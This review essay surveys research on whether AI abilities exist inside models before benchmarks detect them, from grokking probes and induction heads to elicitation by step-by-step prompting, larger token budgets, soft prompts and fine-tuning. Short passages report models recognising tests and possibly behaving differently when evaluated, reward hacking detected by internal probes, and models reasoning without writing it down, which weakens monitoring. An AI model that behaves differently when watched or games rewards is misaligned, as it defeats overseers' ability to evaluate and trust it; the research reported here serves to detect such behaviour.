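Naidu and colleagues show the length of the plateau in the loss in graphs but give no single figure for it, since it varied with the problem and its size. On the largest-sum problem, there was no plateau for lists of 8 numbers, but one appeared as the lists grew longer. They suggest that getting some of the carries right does not prevent errors in the answer, so the loss barely changes until the model gets every part of the computation right.

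To test whether the network used a quiet feature, the researchers erased it from the internal signals and measured the loss again. For comparison, they erased a randomly chosen direction.

| Problem and feature | Loss before | Feature erased | Random direction erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition, carry | 0.00000000075 | 0.031 | 0.00000000078 |
| 16-bit addition, next input digit | 0.00000000075 | 0.00000000075 | 0.00000000085 |
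| 32-bit addition, next input digit | 0.00000000015 | 0.79 | 0.000035 |
| Search, queue | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |

Erasing the carry multiplied the loss by about 40 million, but only to 0.031, which still corresponds to a probability of about 97% for each correct digit. Erasing the next input digit made no difference in 16-bit addition, but in 32-bit addition it left the model doing worse than a coin toss. So some readable features have a large effect on the network's performance, but at least one had none.

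The near-zero losses before erasing also show that these models had already mastered addition. The test therefore shows that a finished model uses the carry, but not whether the carry did anything during the quiet period, when the model's answers were poor. Many of the quiet features also became harder to read again after the loss fell, possibly because the network had replaced them.

### An ability that plain prompts missed

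In the experiments above, the internal change came before the network could do the task. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, report a different delay, in which a network could already do the task but did not do it when prompted in the ordinary way. They trained diffusion models, which produce a picture by gradually removing noise, to draw coloured circles. The training pictures showed large red, large blue and small red circles. The test was to draw a small blue circle, which was not in the training pictures. The prompt was a short list of numbers giving the colour and size, and a separate network judged whether the picture was right.

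With plain prompts, some of the five runs produced small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, and the others failed. Park and colleagues then tried two other ways to get these circles from the same checkpoints. The first method was to exaggerate the colour in the prompt, asking for a much purer blue than any in the training data. The second was to alter the signals inside the network, adding more of the component for "blue" and subtracting some of the component for "large". Both methods worked in all five runs, from about 6,000 steps.

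On this evidence, the model had the capability at around 6,000 steps, and a test with plain prompts registered it 2,000 steps late or not at all. Adding "blue" to the network's internals failed before the 6,000-step mark, and two quite different methods began to work at about the same time. This timing counts against the objection that adding "blue" puts the answer in instead of drawing it out. An ordinary user could also type the exaggerated prompt. However, Park and colleagues tried several strengths of each method and, for the exaggerated prompts, reported the best result. Testers can pick the best result only when they know the right answer, as they usually do in a benchmark.

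They explain the delay with a two-phase account of learning. In the first phase, the model suddenly learns to vary colour and size independently. In the second, it learns to connect the prompt to that skill. To test this, they took the embedding module, which translates the prompt into internal signals, from the last checkpoint and put it into earlier ones. If an early checkpoint then draws small blue circles, the rest of the network must already have been able to draw them, and only the translation was missing. In some runs, but not all, the swap worked from about the same point in training as the other two methods. The two phases may therefore happen in separate parts of the network in some runs and be more mixed in others.

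How long the second phase lasts depends on the training data. When Park and colleagues hid the colour word in half of the prompts for one class of shapes, exaggerated prompts worked perfectly after about 1,000 steps, while plain prompts were still failing in three of five runs after 2,000. They also trained a model on photographs of celebrities that included no women in hats. Plain prompts for a woman in a hat never worked in two million steps, but altering the model's internal signals began to produce such images at around 500,000. A tester who used only plain prompts would have concluded throughout training that the model lacked the ability.

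Park and colleagues used simple combinations of two or three visual features in their experiments, and they hypothesize that generative models in general acquire hidden abilities in this way. Their result also differs from grokking in a way that matters for early warning. Nanda and colleagues saw the solution build up gradually inside the network, whereas Park and colleagues found that even the hidden ability arrived abruptly.

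### Future answers that a probe can barely read

A still harder case is a network that holds only a faint trace of an answer it cannot yet give. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, trained a 30-million-parameter model on questions about an invented world of entities and relations. A three-hop question names an entity and three relations to follow in order, such as "the employer of the sister of the neighbour of X". There are 40 possible answers. The model passes its internal signals through the same layers several times before it answers, a design called recurrent depth.

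Lam-Muir trained one version of a model on questions in symbols and another on English-like sentences. After mastering two-hop questions, the symbolic version took 70 epochs to master three-hop questions, and the verbal version took 13,055. The verbal version then mastered four-hop questions in 8 more epochs. During the previous 13,055, its score on 40 held-out four-hop questions had never exceeded 3, and it ended at 0. Lam-Muir does not conclude that the model was developing the ability to answer four-hop questions throughout that period, because the scores alone cannot distinguish this from other explanations.

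Lam-Muir found some evidence of hidden information by training a linear probe to predict the correct answer from the model's internal signals on questions the model still got wrong. On the verbal version, the probe was right 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing, 2.5% for the same probe on an untrained network, and 4.8% for guessing based on how common each answer is.

This is a very weak signal. Out of 1,000 questions, the probe would get about 56 right, against 48 for guessing based only on how common each answer is. All of its correct answers came from 16 of the 40 possible answers. Lam-Muir also repeated the analysis 1,000 times with the answers shuffled, and about a dozen shuffles did as well as the real data (reported p = 0.013). But the shuffled versions averaged only 2.9%, so this test does not establish that the probe's small advantage over the 4.8% baseline is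 real. The symbolic version gave a clearer result. It scored 10.2% against a baseline of 4.6%, and none of the 1,000 shuffles matched it.

Neither figure measures how long the information was there before the model could use it. One could run the probe at successive checkpoints to see when its accuracy begins to rise, but the sample includes only questions the model currently gets wrong, so questions would drop out as the model learned their answers.

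Suppose a teacher gives a weekly test only to pupils who have not yet passed. The average score can fall even if every pupil improves, because the best ones keep leaving. It can also rise if the remaining pupils are easier to teach. Lam-Muir's sample changed in a similar way, with only 54.6% of eligible questions staying eligible from one checkpoint to the next and 8.9% leaving because the model had learned them. Lam-Muir looked for a fixed set of questions that stayed in the sample and included at least two for each of the 40 answers, but no such set lasted even two checkpoints in a row. Lam-Muir therefore did not draw the curve, and whether the faint signal grew during those 13,055 epochs remains unknown.

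### From a readable signal to a warning

A probe's success can easily overstate a network's ability. The probe is an extra component trained on the correct answers, and it may combine scattered information that the network itself never combines. Naidu and colleagues gave each of their probes 10,000 labelled examples. Lam-Muir cites earlier research in which probes recovered properties that the models did not need for their task. In these experiments, a successful probe is therefore weaker evidence than an erasure test, which shows that a network depends on the information. Only Park and colleagues got a model to produce the desired behaviour itself before plain prompts could elicit it.

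Brains may also hold information that behaviour doesn't reveal. *Do Mice Grok?* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed recordings from a smell-processing region of the brains of mice that kept training after their performance was already close to perfect. The activity patterns for the different classes kept moving apart, although the mice's behaviour did not change. Kumar and colleagues argue that this further separation makes what the mice have learned more robust when the task changes. A saturated benchmark would not register a similar change in a network.

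Most of these measures are also hard to use in practice because they depend on knowing the solution. Nanda and colleagues needed the frequencies of the finished network, Naidu and colleagues needed a textbook algorithm, and the embedding swap required the last checkpoint. A company that wants to know whether its model is about to become good at finding software flaws has no finished version to compare it with and no agreed list of the intermediate results that the skill requires.

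Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether internal signals could warn of an ability before it appeared, using 466 grokking runs on clock arithmetic and handwritten digits. Howe measured how early each alarm came and how often it went off in runs where the ability never appeared. For digit networks trained in the usual way, the best combination of signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay, and no false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure. Howe tested the alarm on runs not used to design it, which makes the result stronger evidence than a pattern found afterwards.

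The alarm stopped working when Howe changed the training method, because the change disrupted the signals that had kept false alarms down. A simpler probe still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms elsewhere. A fresh test showed that another signal, which had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, was mostly detecting the change in training method rather than the approaching ability.

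On clock arithmetic, no alarm met Howe's limit of one false alarm in twenty. Some networks built the right internal structure but never generalised. Their progress signals were stronger than those of the successful networks just before the jump in score, so an alarm sensitive enough to detect the successful networks would also have gone off for the networks that never generalised.

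## Evidence from language models during training

Researchers cannot simply repeat the clock arithmetic experiments on language models, because a language model learns many skills at once from mixed text, and most of those skills have no known solution. But researchers can save checkpoints during training and check whether abilities appear suddenly and whether anything inside the model changes first.

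### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) described the best-known early case, a small circuit that completes repeated text, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The circuit consists of two attention heads, which are transformer components that bring information forward from earlier tokens. If a story mentions "Mrs Green" and the model reads "Mrs" again a page later, the circuit helps it predict "Green".

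1. A head in an early layer has already added to each token's internal signal a record of the token before it. The signal for "Green" therefore includes the fact that "Mrs" preceded it.
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, searches for tokens that followed an earlier "Mrs". It finds "Green" and raises the probability of "Green" as the next word.

The circuit works even for names that were absent from the training data, so it helps with almost any text that repeats itself. Olsson and colleagues measured this kind of learning from context by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. In models with two or more layers, the gap widened abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, just as induction heads formed. The loss curve has a visible bump at the same point, where the loss had been leveling off and then briefly fell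 faster.

One-layer models cannot build the two-step circuit, and they showed neither the bump nor the abrupt improvement. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single head could also use the previous token, one-layer models improved abruptly too. This is good evidence that the circuit causes the improvement in small models. For larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, the evidence is mainly that the circuit and the improvement appear at the same time.

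Unlike in grokking, the circuit and the ability arrived at about the same time, so detecting the circuit would have given little advance warning. Someone who saw only the bump in the loss would have known that something had happened but not what. Such bumps are also rare, and a language model's loss falls smoothly for most of training.

### Breakthroughs hidden in the average loss

A smooth curve does not rule out sudden changes. If a model acquires a thousand skills abruptly, each at a different time and each responsible for a thousandth of the total improvement, the average loss will show a gentle slope. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that this happens throughout training. Their method, POLCA, splits the change in loss in two ways, by example and by direction of movement in the space of possible weights:

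1. A network with nine million weights is a point in a space of nine million dimensions, and every update moves the point. At intervals during training, the researchers find the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, keeping each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones.
2. For every example x and direction b, they estimate how much of the change in loss came from movement along b. The main term is ⟨b, ∇L(x)⟩ × ⟨b, Δθ⟩, the slope of that example's loss along b times the distance the weights moved along b. If the slope is −2 and the weights moved 0.1, the loss on that example fell by about 0.2. A second term corrects for curvature.
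3. They add up these changes over training, which gives each example a separate curve for each direction.
4. Within each direction, a program groups the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

If the curves for a group of examples all drop at the same time, the examples probably depend on the same newly learned skill. Kangaslahti and colleagues call the drop a hidden breakthrough if it begins after the ordinary loss has levelled off.

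The researchers first trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers and tracked 5,000 digits of its answers every 20 training steps. When they grouped the digits by ordinary loss, the groups matched the columns (units, tens and so on) but not the skill of carrying a 1. Even in the group with the most carries, only 51% of the digits involved one, which is about what chance would give, since about half of all random sums carry into any given column after the units. With POLCA, 97% of the digits in the best group involved a carry, and 36% of the groups had a hidden breakthrough, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. POLCA had more chances to produce a group made up almost entirely of carries, because it groups the digits again for each direction, but one of its first two directions already gave a group that was 90% carries.

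They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, when the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them ("Paris, the capital"), it rose for similar phrases in lists, and vice versa. Averaging the loss over both kinds of phrase would have cancelled out part of the change.

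These breakthroughs may not be new abilities. The ordinary loss on the same digits and words changed much more smoothly than the part of it that POLCA assigned to one direction, so a user might have noticed no jump. POLCA therefore gives better evidence of sudden events inside a model than of abilities that a benchmark missed.

The method has an advantage over most of the measures from small networks because nobody has to name the skill beforehand. The program found the carrying group without being told about carrying, although people had to work out what the group had in common. Using the method to detect new skills during training would be harder, because Kangaslahti and colleagues need the finished run to discard directions along which the average loss did not fall by the end. They also acknowledge that the calculations and the closely spaced checkpoints may be too expensive for large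 models. Pythia's later checkpoints are 50 times further apart than the ones in the addition experiment.

### A regular order at irregular times

Another approach is to test many simple skills at every checkpoint and see which come first. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with ten open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Of their 91 tasks, 53 were simple, such as copying a word, naming a country's capital or turning "run" into "running". The other 38 chained simple tasks together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The researchers recorded the first checkpoint at which each model passed a fixed accuracy on each task.

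With the bar at 50%, models acquired skills at different times but in a similar order. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words and, later, translation. Multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came towards the end. To compare the orders, Liu and colleagues set the bar at 80% and calculated rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlations for the 45 pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. The orders matched well even between models trained on quite different mixtures of text and code.

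A developer could use such an order as a rough timetable. When a new model learned to translate single words, testers would know which harder tasks to prepare. But in 22 of 76 comparisons, a chained task passed the threshold before at least one of the simple tasks it was built from. Agreement between models also dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues set the threshold relative to each model's own best score. They argue that a relative threshold is misleading, since a weak model can quickly reach most of a poor final score. That is reasonable, but under a fixed threshold, all the skills a model never acquired tie for last place, so some of the agreement may come from tasks that are too hard for most of the models.

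The timing is also coarse, because Liu and colleagues tested checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the whole change associated with induction heads would have fitted between two such checkpoints.

Liu and colleagues also tried to estimate a model's progress on a chained task from its internal signals. For each task, they averaged the signals just before the model gave a correct answer. They assumed that tasks with similar averages had similar learning curves, and estimated one task's curve from those of the others. The squared correlation between estimated and actual curves averaged between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. For translating a French word into English and capitalising it, one model's estimated curve was off by less than two percentage points on average. For the smallest model, the estimates were off by an average of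 almost 20 points across all tasks.

This method is closer to filling in a missing benchmark score than to forecasting. It estimates a task's score at a given point in training from the other tasks' scores at that same point. It also needs examples that the model answered correctly, which a tester cannot collect for an ability the model does not yet have. Liu and colleagues also left out tasks on which scores hardly changed, mostly word-reversal tasks that stayed near zero, so their results do not show how often the method would predict progress on a skill the model never learns.

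### Geometric signs of emergence

A general measure of a model's internal signals would avoid the need for a separate theory of each skill. In *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, Billa (2026) compared five such measures in small transformers with 405,000 to 85 million parameters, then tried the most promising one on Pythia. Each small model learned eight tasks at once, from copying to multiplication, at three levels of difficulty. Billa counted an ability as acquired at the step when accuracy rose above 10% and stayed there for at least five checkpoints.

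The most promising measure, RankMe, estimates how many dimensions a model uses to represent the examples of a task. The internal signals for 200 examples form a cloud of points, and RankMe describes how the cloud spreads out:

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

pᵢ is the share of the spread along the i-th direction. If the points all lie along one line, RankMe is 1, and if they spread equally in ten directions, it is 10.

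RankMe fell sharply in the first 200 steps of training for every task and model size. For modular arithmetic, it fell to about 2 at every size, which fits the circular solution that Nanda and colleagues found, since a circle lies in a two-dimensional plane. RankMe then recovered, rising on addition, for example, to between 8 and 12 before the model began to get sums right.

To see which measures moved ahead of accuracy, Billa checked whether their changes correlated best with accuracy changes that came later. The smallest model gave these results:

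| Measure | What it describes | Cases in which it led accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | Dimensions used by the internal signals | 86% |
| Fisher effective rank | How many directions the training signal uses | about 62% |
| Gradient covariance rank | Variety in the training signal across examples | about 50% |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalues | Overall curvature of the loss | 17% |
| Local learning coefficient | Complexity of the loss around the current weights | 0% |

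RankMe's median lead was about 700 steps. The model began to succeed at medium-difficulty addition at step 6,000 and multiplication at step 44,500. In larger models, the share of cases in which RankMe led fell to 25% overall, because these models learned the easy tasks during the initial collapse. On the hard tasks, RankMe still led in at least 75% of cases.

However, RankMe was poor at predicting which ability would come next. At medium difficulty, the smallest model learned addition well before modular arithmetic, while the largest learned modular arithmetic first. When the order of two tasks reversed between model sizes, early RankMe values predicted the direction of the change only 26% of the time, which is worse than chance. They did separate easy tasks from hard ones, but the task descriptions alone are enough to do that.

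The lead also disappeared in ordinary language models. Billa tracked RankMe in three Pythia models on grammar, factual recall, arithmetic and other skills. The early collapse recurred, but RankMe changed after performance did in the 160-million-parameter model, and results were mixed in the 410-million-parameter model. The 2.8-billion-parameter model showed no distinct signal around step 65,000, when its arithmetic ability is known to change.

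Billa suggests that RankMe worked in the small models because the measurements used the same kinds of examples as training, whereas Pythia learned from general text with no clear boundaries between tasks. Some of the Pythia test sets were also tiny, one with 16 examples, so a weak signal could have gone unnoticed. Billa describes the work as an anatomy of emergence, "not a prediction tool".

### Internal signals as early warning

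A developer can give an early warning only if it knows what to measure. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, note that most internal detection tools need either labelled examples or a dictionary of internal features built beforehand. They tested whether a model's individual neurons could be used for detection without either. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Choosing the neurons still required a description of what to look for, which a company could write for finding software flaws but not for an ability nobody has thought of.

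Anyone using such an alarm also needs to know how often it will be false. Billa's figures cannot be used to estimate this, because every model eventually learned every task, so no alarm could have predicted an ability that never appeared. The initial collapse in RankMe shows how a false alarm could arise. It happened on all the tasks within 200 steps, so an alarm triggered by it would have gone off for every task, including multiplication, which was some 44,000 steps away. In small networks, Howe found that false alarms also came from structures that never led to useful behaviour and from changes in the training method.

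An alarm that monitors many skills can be fairly accurate and still give mostly false warnings. Suppose a company monitors 200 skills, and its model will acquire four of them before the next round of tests. An alarm that catches three of the four, and goes off by mistake for one in twenty of the other skills, will produce three real warnings and about ten false ones. Repeating the check at every checkpoint creates more chances for false alarms. They would be tolerable if each one led to a small extra test rather than a halt in training.

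Most published work on the largest models focuses on detecting what a model is representing or doing now, which is easier than forecasting. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into ordinary language. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that nothing in this training explicitly rewards descriptions for being readable or faithful, although they found that descriptions became more informative as training went on.

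Anthropic used the tool in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. The tool's descriptions indicated that the model had recognised a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations that users had shared for training. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which can make its score less trustworthy, and its written answers may not reveal this.

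The tool sometimes produces false details, such as a white jacket that the text did not mention. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. The tool also writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so Anthropic considers it impractical for large-scale monitoring during training, when advance notice of an ability would be most useful.

Detecting some kinds of behaviour takes fewer resources. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task. The company's probes can detect this signal in real time, which could help people notice a failure sooner, but they detect reward hacking that is already under way.

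The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's turn towards practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic, where a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Anthropic's team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Turning a model's internal activity into text has proved easier, and Anthropic bases some of its monitors for deployed models on tools that do this. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

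Lindsey also explains why internal monitoring is increasingly needed. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Internal monitoring could make up for some of this lost visibility, but it is uncertain how much. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

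In the invented company, a tool that turns activations into text might have helped in week 16, when the model could already find flaws but often declined to discuss them. The text might have included a flaw that the model's reply left out. In week 11, the tool could at best have described a half-formed mechanism, and someone would still have had to realise what the mechanism would soon make possible.

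## Experiments that draw more ability out of the same model

In the invented company, the model could find software flaws from week 14, but testers who pasted in a program and asked once got nothing useful. Researchers have measured similar gaps in real models. They test the same model in several ways, with little or no change to its weights, so a higher score mostly reflects the testing method.

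### Step-by-step prompting

In early 2022, the largest language models still did badly on word problems that took several steps. Testers usually put a few solved examples before each question. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote out the reasoning in each example instead of giving only the answer. The models then wrote out their own reasoning before answering, and the larger ones did much better on GSM8K, the benchmark of grade-school word problems:

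| Model | Examples with answers only | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Codex (size not given) | 19.7% | 63.1% |

Wei and colleagues also tested simpler explanations for the improvement. LaMDA scored about 6%, no better than before, when it wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning or gave its reasoning after the answer. The improvement therefore depended on writing the intermediate steps before the answer.

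A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues got much of this gain without any examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022). They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then prompted it again for the final answer. A then-recent version of GPT-3 went from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems. Sentences that did not encourage reasoning made no such difference. The model scored 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!" and 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel."

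The original GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, also improved sharply, so this ability went unmeasured for up to two years. For the version that scored 78.7%, the lag was at most about a year, because its training data ran to June 2021. Reynolds and McDonell suggested a similar sentence in 2021 but did not test it across many tasks. When Kojima and colleagues tried that sentence on MultiArith, the model scored 72.2%.

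Some of the gains are smaller than they look. On yes-or-no questions about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, the model scored 12.8% with plain prompting, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Rewording the request for the answer raised this to 53.8%, so the low score was mostly a formatting problem. On MultiArith, the same rewording raised the plain score only to 22.7%, so most of the gain from step-by-step prompting remains. Step-by-step prompting did not help with commonsense questions.

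Finding the right prompt also took some luck. Wei and colleagues wanted a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of the researchers could not write examples that worked, despite their best attempts, but a third wrote examples that let the model solve the task perfectly.

### Gains measured in training compute

Ten points on one benchmark may represent more progress than ten points on another, so *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts gains of this kind into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C, and a new technique then raises its score. If a model without the technique would have needed compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

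A GPT-3 model with about 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model, trained to recognise good solutions, picked one. Together they outscored a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters that gave a single answer. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so generating and selecting solutions improved the smaller model's score by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have.

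| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Web browser | over 13 on long factual questions | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Choosing among 100 solutions | over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
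| Agent that searches through many attempts | over 10 on programming | none | 80 times |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. If a company's training compute grew fourfold each year, a gain of 5 would be equal to about 14 months of growth and a gain of 20 to about 26 months. A user with the right technique could then get the performance of a model one or two years away, at least on the tasks the technique helps with.

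The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the researchers whose results they used may have chosen benchmarks that favored their techniques. The unit is also unreliable where extra training barely raises scores, because even a modest improvement then converts into an enormous amount of compute. One estimate, for fine-tuning on scientific papers combined with a majority vote among answers, was a factor of 1.2 million. The gain from step-by-step prompting was smaller when the team recalculated it with results from newer models.

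### Larger token budgets

Many current models work as agents, which run commands and read the results over long stretches. Testers usually limit how many tokens an agent may use, to keep tests affordable. The AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that until recently this limit rarely affected the results, because many models soon got stuck and gained nothing from more tokens.

Newer models make better use of the extra tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual size. Each model could submit many answers to the same task, and it replaced the older part of its work record with a summary when the record grew too long. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets on expert-level mathematics, command-line work and hard academic questions, but every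 model levelled off within the usual budget on a medical benchmark.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. Models solved around 8% of AISI's short hacking tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. The institute also found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

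AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes 80% of the time. On the short hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A developer that keeps the same limit from one model to the next may therefore miss more ability each time. AISI used the low limit because, without it, the models solved too many of the tasks for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

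How realistic these scores are depends partly on feedback. A hacker can tell from the attack itself whether it worked, but someone with an unsolved academic question gets no such feedback. In one version of the experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again, up to 999 times. In the other, they told it only that they had saved its answer. The team compared the two versions on five benchmarks. Repeated submissions helped on all five, but telling the model which answers were correct mattered most on the academic questions and on one of the two software benchmarks.

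*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that agents solved more hacking challenges as spending rose but did not meaningfully improve at a defensive task. Most models in that study gained little after about 50 tool calls (actions such as running a command), but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new challenges after 800. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found a roughly constant gain from each tenfold increase in compute, with no observed plateau. Claude Mythos Preview was also still improving at the 100-million-token limit of AISI's tests.

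### Soft prompts

More tokens give a model more time, but it may still need a prompt that no tester has thought of. In *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, Nordby (2025) used a computer to search for such a prompt. A language model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, and ordinary prompts can use only the lists that belong to real tokens. A soft prompt adds lists that can hold any numbers. Nordby adjusted these numbers by gradient descent, the method developers use to adjust weights in training, until the model did the task as well as possible. The model's weights did not change.

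The number of soft tokens needed then serves as a distance between the model and the behaviour:

C = min{n : L(n) ≤ T}

L(n) is the model's loss on the task with n soft tokens, and T is the loss that counts as success. Because these tasks had no obvious value for T, Nordby mostly looked for the point where adding tokens stopped helping.

A model with 410 million parameters needed very few soft tokens to repeat a single token forever. One soft token cut its loss from 19.8 to 0.16, and four cut it almost to zero. Chess took many more. A model with 70 million parameters kept improving until it had about 512 soft tokens, which cut its loss from 2.99 to 0.99. Even the best-scoring chess model, which was somewhat larger, struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that these models had no significant hidden chess ability, only mechanisms that the soft prompt could use.

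Nordby used one graphics card and small models, and most of the soft prompts had not finished training. The measured distances are therefore approximate, and in a pathfinding task some models did worse with 64 soft tokens than with 16. The search also requires access to the model's internals. A developer could run it before release, but users could not type the resulting soft prompt into a chat window. Someone would still have to find an ordinary prompt with a similar effect, if one exists.

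### Fine-tuning as a forecast

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can bring out abilities that no prompt reaches. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used it to forecast what larger models would do with ordinary prompts. As Du and colleagues had found, scores on some benchmarks stay at chance until pre-training loss falls below a threshold. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models cross this threshold, and that more examples move it further. They turned this pattern into a forecast:

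1. They took checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters, nearly all of which scored close to chance with ordinary prompts.
2. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on different numbers of examples, D.
3. They modelled the score as A × max(E − L, 0) + B, where L is the checkpoint's pre-training loss and E is the threshold. The score stays at B until L falls below E, then rises in a straight line.
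4. They let the threshold depend on the number of examples, E(D) = k(log D)^α + C, and fitted the whole formula to the results.
5. They extended the curve for E down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave the predicted threshold without fine-tuning.

They compared the forecasts with the actual thresholds of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On a broad exam benchmark and on GSM8K, they could forecast the threshold from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to cross it. On two other benchmarks, they needed models trained with about half that compute. With training compute growing fourfold a year, that would give about a year's notice on the first two benchmarks and six or seven months on the other two.

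Snell and colleagues already knew that larger models could do all four tasks. They also tried a harder programming benchmark on which every Llama 2 model scored below 0.2%, and predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters. They could not check this, because no Llama 2 model is that large. A developer using the method would also need to collect examples of the ability, often a few hundred for the smallest sets.

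### The same preparation for every model

Models differ in how much their training resembled a given test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this difference by fine-tuning 61 open models on the same examples before testing them on each of 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well the rankings from two benchmarks matched. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

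Without fine-tuning, τ averaged 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 76% of model pairs. After fine-tuning, it averaged 0.76, or agreement on about 88%. In one question-answering ranking, Qwen1.5-14B rose from 50th place, just below a GPT-2 model with about a fortieth of its parameters, to 14th. Someone who saw only the original ranking would have badly underestimated what the larger model could do after a little fine-tuning.

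The choice of benchmarks probably made the agreement look somewhat better than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out six candidates because fine-tuning gave odd results on them, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. They also tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters.

### Teaching or revealing

The main objection to the fine-tuning evidence is that the examples may have taught the abilities instead of revealing them, in which case the original low scores were correct. The amount of data gives some indication of which happened. The prompt "Let's think step by step" contains no arithmetic, so it can't have taught GPT-3 any. Zhang and colleagues used up to 50,000 examples per benchmark, which is enough to teach a model a good deal. The few hundred examples in Snell and colleagues' smallest sets are harder to judge. If fine-tuning only revealed a skill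 the models already had, a small set should produce most of the gain and further examples should add little. In their experiments, more data kept moving the threshold, which suggests that the models were learning at least part of the skill.

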